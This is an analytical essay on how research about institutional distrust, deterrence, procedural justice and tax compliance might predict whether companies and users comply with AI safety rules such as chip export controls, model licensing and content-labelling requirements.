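# What research on institutional distrust predicts about compliance with AI safety rules

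## The rules, who must obey them, and what distrust means

AI safety rules are laws and regulations meant to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Some restrict who may buy or rent the advanced chips used to train these systems. Others require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a powerful model, or require marks showing that a machine made a picture, video or text. All of these rules work only if people and companies mostly follow them without constant inspection. Researchers who study vaccination and taxation have long asked how much this kind of compliance depends on trust in the authority behind the rule. The question matters for AI because trust in the relevant authorities is low.

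Trust in government to regulate AI is low even though demand for rules is high. In early 2026, 65% of American adults told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Pew survey from the same weeks, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% distrusted the government to regulate it and 59% distrusted companies. The two surveys used separate samples, so neither measured the overlap, but if both figures hold for the whole adult population, at least 32% of adults think the government has done too little and also distrust it to regulate AI. Other countries show a similar pattern. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) cites a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation necessary, while fewer than half in the United States, Japan and Britain had confidence in their government's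 ability to regulate it.

A person can want a rule because they expect AI companies to cut corners, and still expect the government to write it badly. It is harder to predict what that person will do once the rule exists, because wanting a rule, thinking it legitimate and obeying it are different things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. In *Unpacking the Intersection of Political Trust and AI Regulation*, Ortiz Quintairos Jorge argues from a literature review that declining political trust can undermine the legitimacy and public acceptance of AI regulation. That may well be right, but people who accept a rule may still not comply with it. Even the wish for a rule can weaken when it requires giving something up. In a survey covered by Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), support for international cooperation on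 AI fell from 47% to 34% once it meant that the United States would cede control.

### Trust, distrust and legitimacy

Institutional trust is the belief that a body such as a government, a regulator or a company is competent, honest and acts for the common good. Interpersonal trust is the belief that most other people, including strangers, deserve trust. The two often go together, but not always. According to Bocconi University's *Trust That Can Be Trusted*, mistrust of the institutions handling the COVID-19 pandemic accompanied a rise in trust between people. Bertsou's *Rethinking political distrust* describes a more lasting split. Minority groups in established democracies, with the exception of African Americans, routinely trust politics more than the majority does and trust other people less.

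Distrust is the expectation that an institution is incompetent, dishonest or serves someone else's interests. Bertsou, a political scientist, builds the concept from those three judgements and adds that a distrustful person expects harm to follow. Most people have never heard of the office that licenses exports of AI chips, so they lack trust in it without distrusting it. Pollsters tend not to separate the two. The question wording in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that the 67% in the Pew survey combines people with no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and people with "not too much". Some of them expect harm, while others may only doubt that regulation will achieve much.

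*Trust and distrust in public governance settings* (Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence that one person can both trust and distrust the same institution. The study surveyed 752 people in nine countries who deal professionally with regulators of finance, food safety or data protection. Each rated their trust in the regulator from 0 to 10 and then, as a measure of distrust, rated how watchful their organisation should be in case the regulator's actions harmed it. Many scored high on both. After controls for country, occupation and other factors, the correlation between the two ratings was only −0.187, where −1 would mean exact opposites. People's views of the regulator's ability, good intentions and integrity were closely associated with their trust (0.571) but hardly at all with their watchfulness (−0.114).

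The question about watchfulness is the study's weak point. A bank's compliance manager might admire a regulator and still answer 10 because it can fine the bank. Verhoest and colleagues also concede that people may have been thinking of different parts of the agency's work when they gave the two ratings. So the study is good evidence that trust and wariness coexist, but weaker evidence that trust coexists with distrust in Bertsou's sense. Still, Matthijs Gillissen and Silke Goubin of KU Leuven reach a similar conclusion from survey data on political trust in eight European countries, in work presented by the University of Antwerp (2026). If they are right, a regulator that hires better engineers may win more trust without making anyone less wary of it.

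Legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that one ought to obey it. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) modelled it as a sense of obligation that comes from trustworthy government and from procedural justice, or fairness in how officials make decisions and treat people. Levi (2019) later found this model incomplete. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* argues that a government can keep its promises and follow fair procedures and still lack legitimacy, because people must also accept the justification for its power. Levi's examples are the United States and Britain, where government still works tolerably well by objective standards. Some people there nonetheless reject almost any state intervention in their lives, including gun control and vaccination, and making a health agency more competent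 would not address that objection.

Levi calls trustworthiness "at best" a necessary condition of legitimacy. That caution seems wise, because a driver can think the town council is useless and still feel obliged to pay its parking fines.

### Three kinds of AI rule

Compute controls are rules on who may buy, hold or rent the advanced chips used to train and run AI. The United States has the best-known set, and extended it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned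 buyers, because officials fear that chips sent there will be sent on to other countries. The duty falls on chip makers, resellers, and the firms that run data centres. Shipments leave invoices and customs records, but it is harder to see what happens to a chip after delivery, and customers who rent computing power over the internet never receive a chip at all. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in charge of the controls, presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS (2026) calls these "remote computing arrangements"), and so in effect acknowledges that the activity can move.

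Model licensing requires developers to get official approval before training or releasing certain AI models. The United States has no such federal law, though Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body in 2023. China has a similar requirement. Since August 2023, companies there that offer the public generative AI capable of influencing opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. Licensing the most powerful models would bind only frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI systems. An unlicensed public release would be obvious within hours, but an agency would need inspectors or informants to find an unlicensed training run or a model that a company uses only internally. Large developers cannot easily move their staff and data centres abroad. But if a developer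 publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter, withdrawing the licence will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

Content provenance covers labels, watermarks and signed records that show how a piece of content was made. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data. The rule applies to services that generate content and platforms that carry it, and users must declare AI-made material when they post it. Breaches are hard to notice because a convincing fake without a label looks like an ordinary photograph. Users can also get around the rule in seconds. A screenshot may strip out the hidden record, and a user can run an open-weight image generator at home with the marking switched off.

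| Rule | Who must act | How visible a breach is | How easily the activity can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute controls | Chip makers, resellers, data-centre and cloud firms | Partly: sales leave records, later resale and remote rental may not | Moderately, through third countries |
| Model licensing | A few frontier developers | High for a public release, low for training and internal use | With difficulty, until someone publishes the weights |
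| Content provenance | AI services, platforms, millions of users | Low: a missing mark looks like ordinary content | Very easily |

Ordinary people's willingness to comply should matter most when a rule requires many of them to act and few violations are detected. Provenance rules are therefore the most similar of the three to taxes and vaccination. Licensing is the least similar, because it could in principle succeed even if the public despised the regulator, as long as a handful of companies complied.

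### Five responses to a rule

People can comply for different reasons. Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl (2008), in *Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance*, observe that two people may pay the same tax, one because evasion looks too costly and the other out of a sense of obligation to the community. Voluntary compliance means obeying a rule because one thinks it right, while enforced compliance means obeying for fear of detection and punishment. The two may look the same to an observer until audits stop. The motives also mix. Levi calls people "quasi-voluntary" when they do what the law requires out of confidence and obligation, and holds that part of this confidence comes from seeing that the government can punish those who do not pay their share.

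Creative compliance means meeting the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. The classic account, by the socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet, includes an example from Britain. Financial firms avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying part of their staff's salaries in shares. When the government extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, the firms switched to fine wine, which had a clear cash value but was not traded on an exchange.

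*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) also describes the "orphan subsidiary", a device for keeping debts and losses out of a company's accounts. British law at the time defined a subsidiary as a company in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. So the parent took exactly half the shares and its bank took the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent therefore controlled every decision, even though the company did not legally count as its subsidiary. A developer could avoid an AI rule with a numerical threshold in a similar way. If a licence were required only above a fixed amount of training computation, the developer could stay just below that amount.

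This response is attractive because it is hard to punish. A regulator must first establish that the conduct was a breach, and a company that loses on that point has usually lost a legal dispute, without the stigma of fraud.

Evasion means breaking a rule and hiding the breach, or moving the activity to where the rule does not apply. Open refusal means breaking the rule without hiding it, as when a parent refuses a compulsory vaccine and tells the school why, or a developer publishes an unlicensed model in protest. McBarnet groups secret and open breaches together as non-compliance. Separating them is useful in a study of distrust because open refusal is much easier to count and the motives can differ. Someone who refuses openly disputes the authority's right to make the rule and often wants others to join, while an evader may have no objection to the rule and only want to avoid the burden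 of complying.

### Individuals and companies

The main difficulty in applying this research to AI is that most of it concerns individuals, while most AI safety rules bind companies. *Trust, trust repair, and public health* (Kalulu, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 194 quantitative studies. Of these, 154 treated trust as a possible cause of health behaviour or health outcomes, and the outcomes they examined most often were vaccination, actual or intended, and precautions such as masks and handwashing. These are choices people make about their own bodies. Some tax research does cover businesses. *Drivers of tax compliance* (Dimitras, Fourlas and colleagues, 2025), for instance, surveyed 1,761 Greek micro-firms, but the attitudes of a firm that small are more or less those of its owner.

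Lawyers, executives and investors all shape how a frontier developer responds to a rule, so it makes little sense to ask whether the company as a whole feels obliged to obey. The study by Verhoest and colleagues is more relevant than most, since 202 of its respondents belonged to regulated organisations, but it measured how they regarded the regulator, not whether their organisations complied. McBarnet's work, based on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators, is probably the better guide. Creative compliance takes money and expertise, and frontier developers have plenty of both. On that evidence, a large company that dislikes a rule is likely to look for a gap in its wording long before it considers defying it, whatever the public thinks of the regulator.

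Public distrust can still affect companies indirectly. Voters choose the legislators who pass a rule, fund its enforcement or repeal it, and Bertsou argues that distrustful citizens make it harder for any government to enact and carry out policy. Local officials can delay a data centre, and in the United States juries decide many lawsuits against companies. Companies' own staff may matter most, because they see what inspectors cannot. Kirchler and colleagues point out that trust in an authority adds to its power when people help it, and they give whistle-blowing on corporate tax evasion as their example. By the same logic, an engineer who knows about an unlicensed training run but distrusts the regulator may tell a journalist instead, or tell nobody.

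These routes are inferences from how such institutions work. Distrust of AI companies tends to strengthen a rule, since it gives voters a reason to demand enforcement and jurors a reason to award damages, but distrust of the government tends to weaken the rule. Many people hold both attitudes, so the net effect on a company is hard to predict from a poll. Users are the simplest case because a provenance rule can bind them directly. A person deciding whether to label a video is in much the same position as a taxpayer deciding whether to declare cash income.

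## Theories of why people obey rules

A taxpayer who earns cash can leave it off the tax return and will probably get away with it. Economists have the simplest account of whether that person will report it. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders want much the same things as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts by breaking the law.

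### Deterrence

Becker's assumption implies that a person complies with a duty, such as filing a tax return or labelling a video, when the cost of complying is no more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose a safety audit costs a company $2 million, the fine for skipping it is $10 million, and the regulator catches one offender in ten. The expected fine is $1 million, so the company skips the audit. Doubling either the fine or the detection rate would raise the expected fine to $2 million, just enough for the company to comply.

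*What Is Intrinsic Compliance Motivation?* (Feldman, 2025) reviews research in which people respond more to the likelihood of detection than to the severity of the punishment. In this research, frequent inspections with small fines work better than rare inspections with large fines, even when the expected fine is the same. Becker knew of this pattern and explained it by supposing that offenders like risk. Whatever the explanation, a law with enormous fines and hardly any inspectors probably deters less than the size of its fines suggests.

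Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972, and Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, restates the result. Let t be the tax rate, p the chance of detection, and θ the rate that a caught evader pays on hidden income. Hiding one more pound of income saves t for certain and costs θ with probability p, so hiding at least some income pays whenever

t > pθ

This condition does not depend on how cautious a person is, because even a nervous person should make a small enough bet when the odds are favourable. Caution only limits how much income the person hides. If θ is twice t, everyone whose chance of detection is below one half should cheat a little. Realistic audit rates are well below one in ten, so the model seems to imply that nearly everyone evades tax.

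Sandmo has two replies to critics who find that absurd. People may overestimate the chance of an audit, and they base their decision on that estimate. Many also have little opportunity to cheat, because in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority and an employee who understates them is almost certain to be caught. This is a good defence, and it suggests that some compliance that looks like civic virtue is the result of good record-keeping. The equivalent for compute controls would be to require cloud firms to report their large customers.

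The model is harder to defend when people give up far more than money. Levi (1998), in *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, points out that democracies obtain both taxes and soldiers "well beyond the point explicable by coercion", even though no private calculation could make a war worth dying in. Sandmo adds a "conscience tax" to the model. If hiding income makes people feel bad, t must exceed pθ by some margin before they start. This changes who evades, but not how people who already evade respond to penalties. Becker's equations also include law-abidingness, as part of a catch-all variable. Neither economist explains where conscience or law-abidingness comes from or what might destroy it, and anyone worried about distrust needs to know both.

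### Fair procedure and felt duty

The psychologist Tom Tyler traces obedience to how officials behave. According to Tyler, Goff and MacCoun's *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (2015), people notice whether an authority lets them speak, decides neutrally, treats them with respect and seems sincere. If it does, they come to see it as legitimate, feel they ought to obey it, and do so even when nobody is checking. They also volunteer help, for instance by reporting crimes or acting as witnesses.

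Feeling a duty to obey a rule is different from agreeing with it morally. Most people think murder is wrong and would avoid it without a law, but many see nothing wrong with downloading music illegally, so conscience does little to make them obey copyright law. People may still obey a rule they think misguided if they see the authority behind it as legitimate. Content provenance looks more like the music case because few people feel guilty about posting an unlabelled AI picture. A labelling rule would therefore have to rely heavily on respect for whoever made the rule.

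Tyler and colleagues accept that deterrence works but argue that governments overrate it because constant surveillance is expensive. They report that, in a survey of Chicago residents, legitimacy predicted everyday compliance with the law better than fear of punishment did. They consider deterrence practical in some conditions, such as when there are independent records or only a small group of known people to watch. Frontier AI developers are such a group, although inspectors would still need to see what happens inside the companies.

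Researchers disagree about why fair treatment matters, and Feldman describes two explanations. In one, people use the procedure as a clue to whether the law itself will be fair. In the other, people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the group. Neither explanation applies easily to a corporation. A company with a legal department can study the law directly instead of inferring its fairness from how officials behave, and it has no sense of belonging to protect, although its staff do. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) mentions a study in which professional tax representatives cared about dignified treatment in an audit, as their clients did, but gave more weight to the outcome.

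MacCoun also raises the possibility that if people accept bad outcomes because someone listened to them politely, an authority can use politeness to manipulate them. An AI regulator could hold generous public hearings, ignore what it heard, and still gain unearned obedience. Tyler's theory explains why people obey a rule but doesn't establish that the rule deserves obedience.

### Contingent consent

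In *The Contingencies of Consent*, Margaret Levi (1997) argues that consent depends on believing that the government deals fairly and also that most other people are doing their part. In her account, people are unlikely to feel obliged to comply when they believe that officials have ignored their interests, betrayed them or pursued immoral policies. Willing citizens also become less willing when they discover that others are not contributing.

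That second belief gives enforcement another purpose. In the deterrence account, a fine matters because it frightens potential offenders. Levi (1996), in *A State of Trust*, argues that it also reassures people who were never going to offend, because those who choose not to free-ride are "eager not to become suckers". By the same logic, a developer that has paid for a licence will watch what happens to a rival that has not.

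Levi's example is Australia in the 1970s. Levi and colleagues describe protests by workers who had tax withheld from their pay while wealthier people evaded it easily. Evidence of widespread evasion weakened general compliance and set off tax revolts. Prime Minister Robert Hawke later tried to repair the damage by renegotiating tax policy with citizens at what Levi likens to a small constitutional convention. The case fits the theory well, but deterrence theory could also help explain it, because news of easy evasion showed people that the risk was low.

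Levi and Tyler disagree about where trust comes from. Levi bases it on incentives, and places Tyler among those who trace it to social bonds. In Levi's view, people have good reason to trust officials who would lose something by breaking their word. Independent courts, competitive elections and merit-based hiring help create those incentives. An AI regulator following Tyler's theory would put effort into respectful hearings, while one following Levi's would accept limits on its own power, such as published criteria and appeals that it can lose.

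### Motivational postures and responsive regulation

Distrust varies in kind as well as degree. Valerie Braithwaite, an Australian psychologist, distinguished five "motivational postures" that people and organisations take towards an authority, first in research on nursing homes and later on taxpayers. The committed believe in the system's goals. Those who capitulate accept its power and go along with it. Resisters think the authority is unfair and want it to behave better. The disengaged have given up on it, and game-players treat the law as something to get around, which is the attitude behind creative compliance.

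Someone with a resistant posture may still pay everything they owe while complaining loudly. But a person's posture should affect how they react to being corrected. A resister still cares what the authority does, so a fair hearing may help. The disengaged are not listening, and a game-player will probably use the hearing to look for loopholes. Levi cites Braithwaite's research on affirmative action rules, which found that those who had to comply often doubted the government's goodwill and thought its goals differed from their own.

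Responsive regulation is a strategy for an authority that cannot tell in advance which posture it faces. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described it in 1992 as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with advice and persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then fines, then prosecution, and at the top it can suspend or revoke a licence. It moves back down when the offender begins to cooperate. Starting with persuasion avoids insulting people who meant to comply, and the threat of harsher penalties gives everyone else a reason to cooperate early.

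The enforcement pyramid depends on repeated dealings with the same party and on a final sanction that people believe the regulator would use. Licensing could easily meet the first condition, since a regulator would deal with the same few developers for years. The second is more doubtful if a government relies on a developer's models and would hesitate to shut them down. The pyramid barely works for provenance rules, because no agency can reason patiently with millions of people who post pictures.

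### Combining the theories

One inequality can hold most of these ideas. It is only an illustration, and none of these writers proposed it. A person complies if

c ≤ pF + L + k·s

Here c is the cost of complying and pF is the expected penalty, as in the deterrence account. L is the felt duty to obey, which Tyler attributes to fair procedure and Levi to trustworthy government. s is the share of other people who comply, from 0 to 1, and k is the weight the person gives to what those others do. Postures do not fit neatly into these terms, though a committed person has a high L and a game-player spends money to lower c.

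Suppose that c is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across the population and that pF is 30. Suppose first that people ignore each other, so that k = 0. If L is 40, everyone with a cost of up to 70 complies, which is 70% of the population. If a scandal cuts L by 30 points to 10, the threshold drops to 40, and compliance also falls by 30 percentage points, to 40%.

Now let k = 30. With L at 40 and everyone complying, the threshold is 30 + 40 + 30 = 100, so full compliance sustains itself. When L falls to 10, the threshold falls to 70 and 30% of people stop complying. Once the rest notice that s is now 0.7, the threshold falls to 30 + 10 + 21 = 61 and another 9% stop, which leads a few more to do the same. Compliance settles where s = (40 + 30s)/100, which gives s = 40/70, or about 57%.

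The same loss of felt duty has therefore lowered compliance by 43 points instead of 30, because each defection prompts others. Caring about what others do makes compliance less stable, but it is not harmful in itself, since compliance is still higher than the 40% found when people ignored each other. It also makes enforcement more effective, because each person the regulator brings back encourages others to return. To restore full compliance by enforcement alone, the regulator would have to double the expected penalty from 30 to 60.

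These figures depend heavily on how costs are spread. Suppose everyone's cost lies between 60 and 100, again evenly spread, and k is still 30. As before, everyone complies when L is 40. When L falls to 10, the threshold drops to 70, and only a quarter of people still comply. Their example then adds only 7.5 points, which lowers the threshold to 47.5, below everyone's cost, so nobody complies. A group of people or companies with similar costs can therefore go from full compliance to none after a shock that would leave some members of a more varied group still complying.

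Adding the terms also assumes they are independent, which they may not be. Penalties might weaken people's sense of duty, an effect called crowding out. Trust might raise the chance of detection, since it encourages whistle-blowing. Kirchler and colleagues' "slippery slope" framework, which treats trust and power as two routes to compliance, allows for such interactions.

The terms mean something different for a company. L is probably small, and k·s is largely commercial, since a company loses less business by running a slow safety test when its rivals must run it too. Feldman argues in *Can Corporations Be Trusted?* that corporations present both greater challenges and greater opportunities for voluntary compliance than individuals do. The challenges include competitive pressure and managers' legal duties to the company. If L is already close to zero, public distrust of the government can't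 lower it much further, and the developer's behaviour depends mostly on inspection and on its rivals.

### What should happen when distrust rises

| Theory | Prediction when distrust rises | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | No change, unless people also revise their estimate of the penalty, the risk of detection or the cost of complying | Compliance falls after a scandal although all three estimates stay the same |
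| Fair procedure | Compliance falls if the distrust comes from unfair treatment, even with the same penalties | Fairer treatment strengthens felt duty but leaves behaviour unchanged |
| Contingent consent | Compliance falls after broken promises or visible free-riding, and the fall feeds on itself | People learn that many others evade and carry on complying |
| Postures and responsive regulation | The response varies: resisters object, the disengaged ignore the rule, game-players look for loopholes | Posture does not predict how people react to persuasion or penalties |

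These predictions concern compliance with a rule, not support for it, and distrust may even increase the demand for regulation. They also depend on whom people distrust and why. Someone who thinks an agency is incompetent may expect never to be caught, which lowers p. Someone who thinks it is corrupt may feel no duty to obey it, which lowers L. Someone who distrusts AI companies may assume that they all cheat, which lowers the perceived value of s. A survey that measures only how much people trust the government cannot separate these effects.

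Some findings fit poorly with theories based on felt duty. Feldman and co-authors measured the sense of obligation to obey the law among 716 law students in the Netherlands, the United States, Israel and China. They found no significant differences between the countries, although their governments are very different. If felt duty closely followed the quality of institutions, the students' answers should have differed by country. But law students are an unusual group, and Feldman accepts that the measure may have been too crude. Levi and colleagues surveyed a much broader sample of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. They found considerable evidence that trustworthy and fair government is associated with willingness to defer to the police, courts and tax department. Their results support a link between trust and stated willingness to defer, but they did not test whether that willingness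 affects behaviour.

Relying on behaviour alone creates the opposite problem. Levi's *Trustworthy Government* (2022) criticises surveys of trust and favours studying compliance and refusal directly. But if researchers infer trust from compliance, they cannot then use trust to explain compliance, and L becomes a label for any compliance that deterrence does not explain. Levi tries to avoid this by studying each community closely enough to learn its motives, and one of the cases shows how hard that is. French-speaking Canadians almost never volunteered for the two world wars, while English-speaking Canadians did so in large numbers. The French speakers thought that the federal government had broken its promises on bilingual education, which affects L. They also feared receiving orders in English that some of them would not understand. That fear belongs under c, and it would have stopped some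 of them from volunteering even if they had trusted the government completely.

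## Scenario and field experiments on trust and enforcement

If a survey finds that people who trust the tax office also pay more of their tax, trust may make them pay, or honest people may think better of officials. An experiment can separate these explanations by changing one thing, such as the strength of enforcement, for only some people, chosen at random. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on tax, and criminologists have run them on policing.

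### The slippery slope framework

In Kirchler and colleagues' slippery slope framework, tax compliance depends on trust in the authorities and on power, meaning taxpayers' belief that the authorities can detect and punish evasion. Either can produce high compliance without the other. Trust leads to voluntary compliance, so people register, file on time and declare income an inspector would never have found. Power leads to enforced compliance, which the authority has to keep paying for audits to maintain.

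The framework is less definite about how power affects trust. More audits could increase trust, because honest taxpayers see that cheats are being caught, or reduce it if honest taxpayers feel that the government suspects them.

The largest test of these ideas is *Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (2019), in which Batrancea, Nichita and colleagues gave 14,509 students a description of a fictional country called Varosia. It matched each student's own country in size and population, which made it easier to imagine without bringing in opinions about the student's own government.

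Each student read one of four descriptions of Varosia, chosen at random. In the high-trust versions, citizens trusted the authorities, who were transparent, gave free tax advice and cared what people thought. In the low-trust versions, the authorities did none of this and citizens did not trust them. In the high-power versions, the authorities had a large budget for fighting evasion, prosecuted it effectively and imposed heavy fines. In the low-power versions, the opposite was true. The students then imagined running their own business there and answered questions on nine-point scales.

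Students reported how likely they would be to pay their taxes honestly (intended compliance), how far they would pay to support the state and other citizens (voluntary compliance), and how far they would pay because they feared punishment (enforced compliance). For evasion, they considered five tempting situations, such as leaving a cash payment off the tax return when the customer did not want an invoice.

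The averages below follow from the study's estimates for a man of average age. Women gave somewhat more compliant answers.

| Authorities in Varosia | Intended compliance | Voluntary compliance | Enforced compliance | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust, low power | 4.86 | 5.48 | 3.70 | 5.86 |
| High trust, low power | 6.29 | 6.33 | 3.77 | 5.30 |
| Low trust, high power | 6.50 | 5.22 | 6.33 | 5.59 |
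| High trust, high power | 7.56 | 6.55 | 6.18 | 4.88 |

From the base of 4.86, trust alone raised intended compliance by 1.43 and power alone raised it by 1.64. Together they raised it by 2.70, which is 0.37 less than the sum of the separate effects. The shortfall was largest in countries such as Australia, Sweden and Switzerland, where people generally trust the authorities. Batrancea and colleagues suggest that strict enforcement may provoke resistance among people who already comply. The shortfall may instead reflect the limit of the scale, because a student who has already answered 8 out of 9 can hardly go any higher.

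The most important result for a distrusted regulator is that power crowded out voluntary compliance, lowering it by 0.26 on average, when people had little reason to trust the authority. When trust was high, power raised voluntary compliance by an average of 0.22.

The effect was small, however, at roughly 0.15 of a standard deviation. Of the 44 countries, 13 showed a significant fall and the other 31 showed no significant change. In the same low-trust versions of Varosia, power raised intended compliance by 1.64. On these figures, an authority with little trust that becomes stricter should expect compliance to rise considerably and people's willingness to comply to fall slightly.

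On the evasion questions, trust alone lowered the score by 0.56 and power alone by 0.27. Power may have had less effect because the students realised that even a well-funded inspector would struggle to find an unrecorded cash payment. Neither trust nor power predicted very well who would cheat, though. The researchers' fullest model explained 6% of the variation in the evasion answers, compared with 21% for intended compliance.

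### What the students could not show

The students were randomly assigned the descriptions they read, so the descriptions must have caused the differences in their answers. The experiment doesn't show whether they would cause similar differences in actual tax payments. The students were about 21 years old, most studied economics or business, and probably few had paid much tax. Batrancea and colleagues reply that students and real taxpayers have behaved alike in other research. But promising to pay an imaginary tax costs nothing, and students may give the answer that seems respectable.

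The descriptions also changed several things at once. Students in the high-trust versions learned that other citizens trusted the authorities, and they may have inferred that other citizens paid their taxes. The trust effect could therefore combine a stronger sense of duty to obey with reassurance that others are doing their share. The descriptions presented the low-trust authorities as secretive and unhelpful, but not as corrupt or hostile, so the experiment tested a lack of trust more directly than distrust. People who expect an authority to harm them might react more strongly to its power.

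In *Perceptions of trust and power are associated with tax compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues (2023) later used the students' answers to calculate trust and power scores for each of the 44 countries and regions. Higher scores on either were associated with less corruption and a smaller shadow economy, meaning business that people hide from the authorities. This gives some reason to take the questionnaire answers seriously. But it is a correlation across 44 places, and the same underlying conditions in well-run countries may lead to both trusted officials and little hidden business.

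### Does fair treatment make people obey?

If power works better alongside trust, an authority that lacks trust needs a way to gain it. Tyler proposes fair procedures, which should lead people to see the authority as legitimate and therefore obey it. Most of the evidence comes from policing, and researchers disagree about how much of it shows cause and effect.

Experiments give the theory some support. Pósch (2018), in *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, analysed a Scottish police trial and five experiments with people recruited online in Britain and the United States. Fair treatment increased the legitimacy of the police. Of the parts of legitimacy, a felt duty to obey influenced compliance with the law, while a sense of shared values with the police influenced willingness to cooperate with them. Fairness seemed to work by giving people a sense of personal power rather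 than through their identification with the group, which counts against the idea that people value respect mainly as a sign of belonging.

Online experiments have the same weakness as Varosia, since reading about a police officer is very different from meeting one. An officer who listens politely in a written scenario may also seem more competent or more law-abiding, so that the experiment changes more than fairness. *The use of experimental vignettes in studying police procedural justice* (Nivette, Nägel and Stan, 2024) systematically reviewed 20 publications, partly to see how far their scenarios contained or allowed for such confusions.

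The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the whole body of research in 2017. Their review, Tyler's reply and their response all appear in volume 13 of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*. Nagin and Telep accepted that people who think the police treat them fairly also tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate usually report obeying the law. But they found no good evidence that a policy of fairer treatment would lead people to break fewer laws. Someone who grew up respecting authority might both obey the law and judge police officers generously, without either causing the other.

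Tyler agreed that little research had tested the theory directly in policing, but argued that large literatures in social psychology and management made it plausible enough to act on. In response, Nagin and Telep noted how much Tyler had conceded and said the remaining dispute was about what to tell policymakers. They wanted researchers to be frank about the weakness of the evidence.

Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, returned to the question with newer studies and reached much the same conclusion about crime, although they found encouraging signs that training changes officers' attitudes. Their objection went beyond the shortage of randomised trials. They argued that people form their opinion of the police over a lifetime, from family, community and history, so a few polite encounters are unlikely to change it. They especially doubted that fair treatment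 would reduce crimes such as theft and assault, because the laws against these acts already have lasting legitimacy. This last argument applies less to a duty to label AI images, which has no such legitimacy.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) later tested the theory on 120 high-crime street segments in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. The researchers gave half of the participating officers 40 hours of training in fair treatment and sent them to a randomly chosen half of the streets. Observers who rode along without knowing which officers had been trained found the trained officers more respectful. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests, and residents of their streets became less likely than those on the comparison streets to say that the police harassed people or used too much force.

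Recorded crime fell by 14% relative to the comparison streets during the trial. Residents' belief in the legitimacy of the police hardly changed, although Tyler's theory says that legitimacy connects fair treatment to obedience. If people did obey the law more, they did so for some other reason. Weisburd and colleagues say that their findings do not support the theory's account of how fairness works, but note that untrained officers did much of the policing on these streets and may have diluted the effect.

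The fall in crime is uncertain. Officers write the incident reports, so officers who make fewer arrests might also record fewer crimes. Calls from the public, which officers do not control, fell by 9%, which could be due to chance. But recorded crime fell more than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests in either group, so changes in arrests probably do not explain the whole fall.

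A review of police training summarised in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* found a similar pattern. Across eight evaluations, people who dealt with officers trained in fair treatment had 1.62 times the odds of reporting compliance and cooperation. The estimate for legitimacy was almost as large, at 1.58 across seven evaluations, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect, so these evaluations do not establish whether fair treatment increases legitimacy.

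In *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, Thacher (2019) objects more broadly that people also care what an authority does to them, however politely it does it. Thacher cites a study of video footage in which the outcome of a police encounter affected trust much more than the fairness observers could see. Surveys that suggest otherwise may have measured the wrong thing. One influential survey measured fair outcomes by asking whether minorities get worse service, and fair procedure by asking whether the police treat everyone equally, a difference few respondents would have noticed.

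### Letters to real taxpayers

Tax offices can test the effects of fairness more easily than police forces can. They send thousands of letters and later see who files a return, so researchers can vary the wording and measure behaviour without relying on surveys.

In *A Letter from the Tax Office*, Wenzel randomly assigned one of three reminder letters to each of 2,052 Australians who had missed the deadline for their tax return. One explained and justified the demand, another showed consideration and respect, and the third was the tax office's standard notice. In a separate test, 199 students had judged both new letters fairer than the standard one. *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*, which describes the same three types of letter, calls the evidence "weak and inconsistent" overall, with some promising results.

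In a larger Australian experiment, reported in *Trying to Make a Good First Impression*, some people who had never filed a tax return got a friendly welcome letter and others got a standard letter about penalties and interest. The two letters had surprisingly similar effects on compliance. Newcomers have had little time to come to resent the tax office, so a friendly letter should have had a good chance of working. Perhaps both letters worked mainly by telling people that they had to file.

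Clear wording has a better record. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers* reports that simpler messages in Belgium raised the share of people who filed from 31.7% to 34.3%. Researchers estimated that the messages brought in $18.4 million and cost $83,486, though most people who got a reminder still did not file. Some of what looks like defiance is probably confusion or delay, and a clearer letter can reduce both without changing anyone's opinion of the government.

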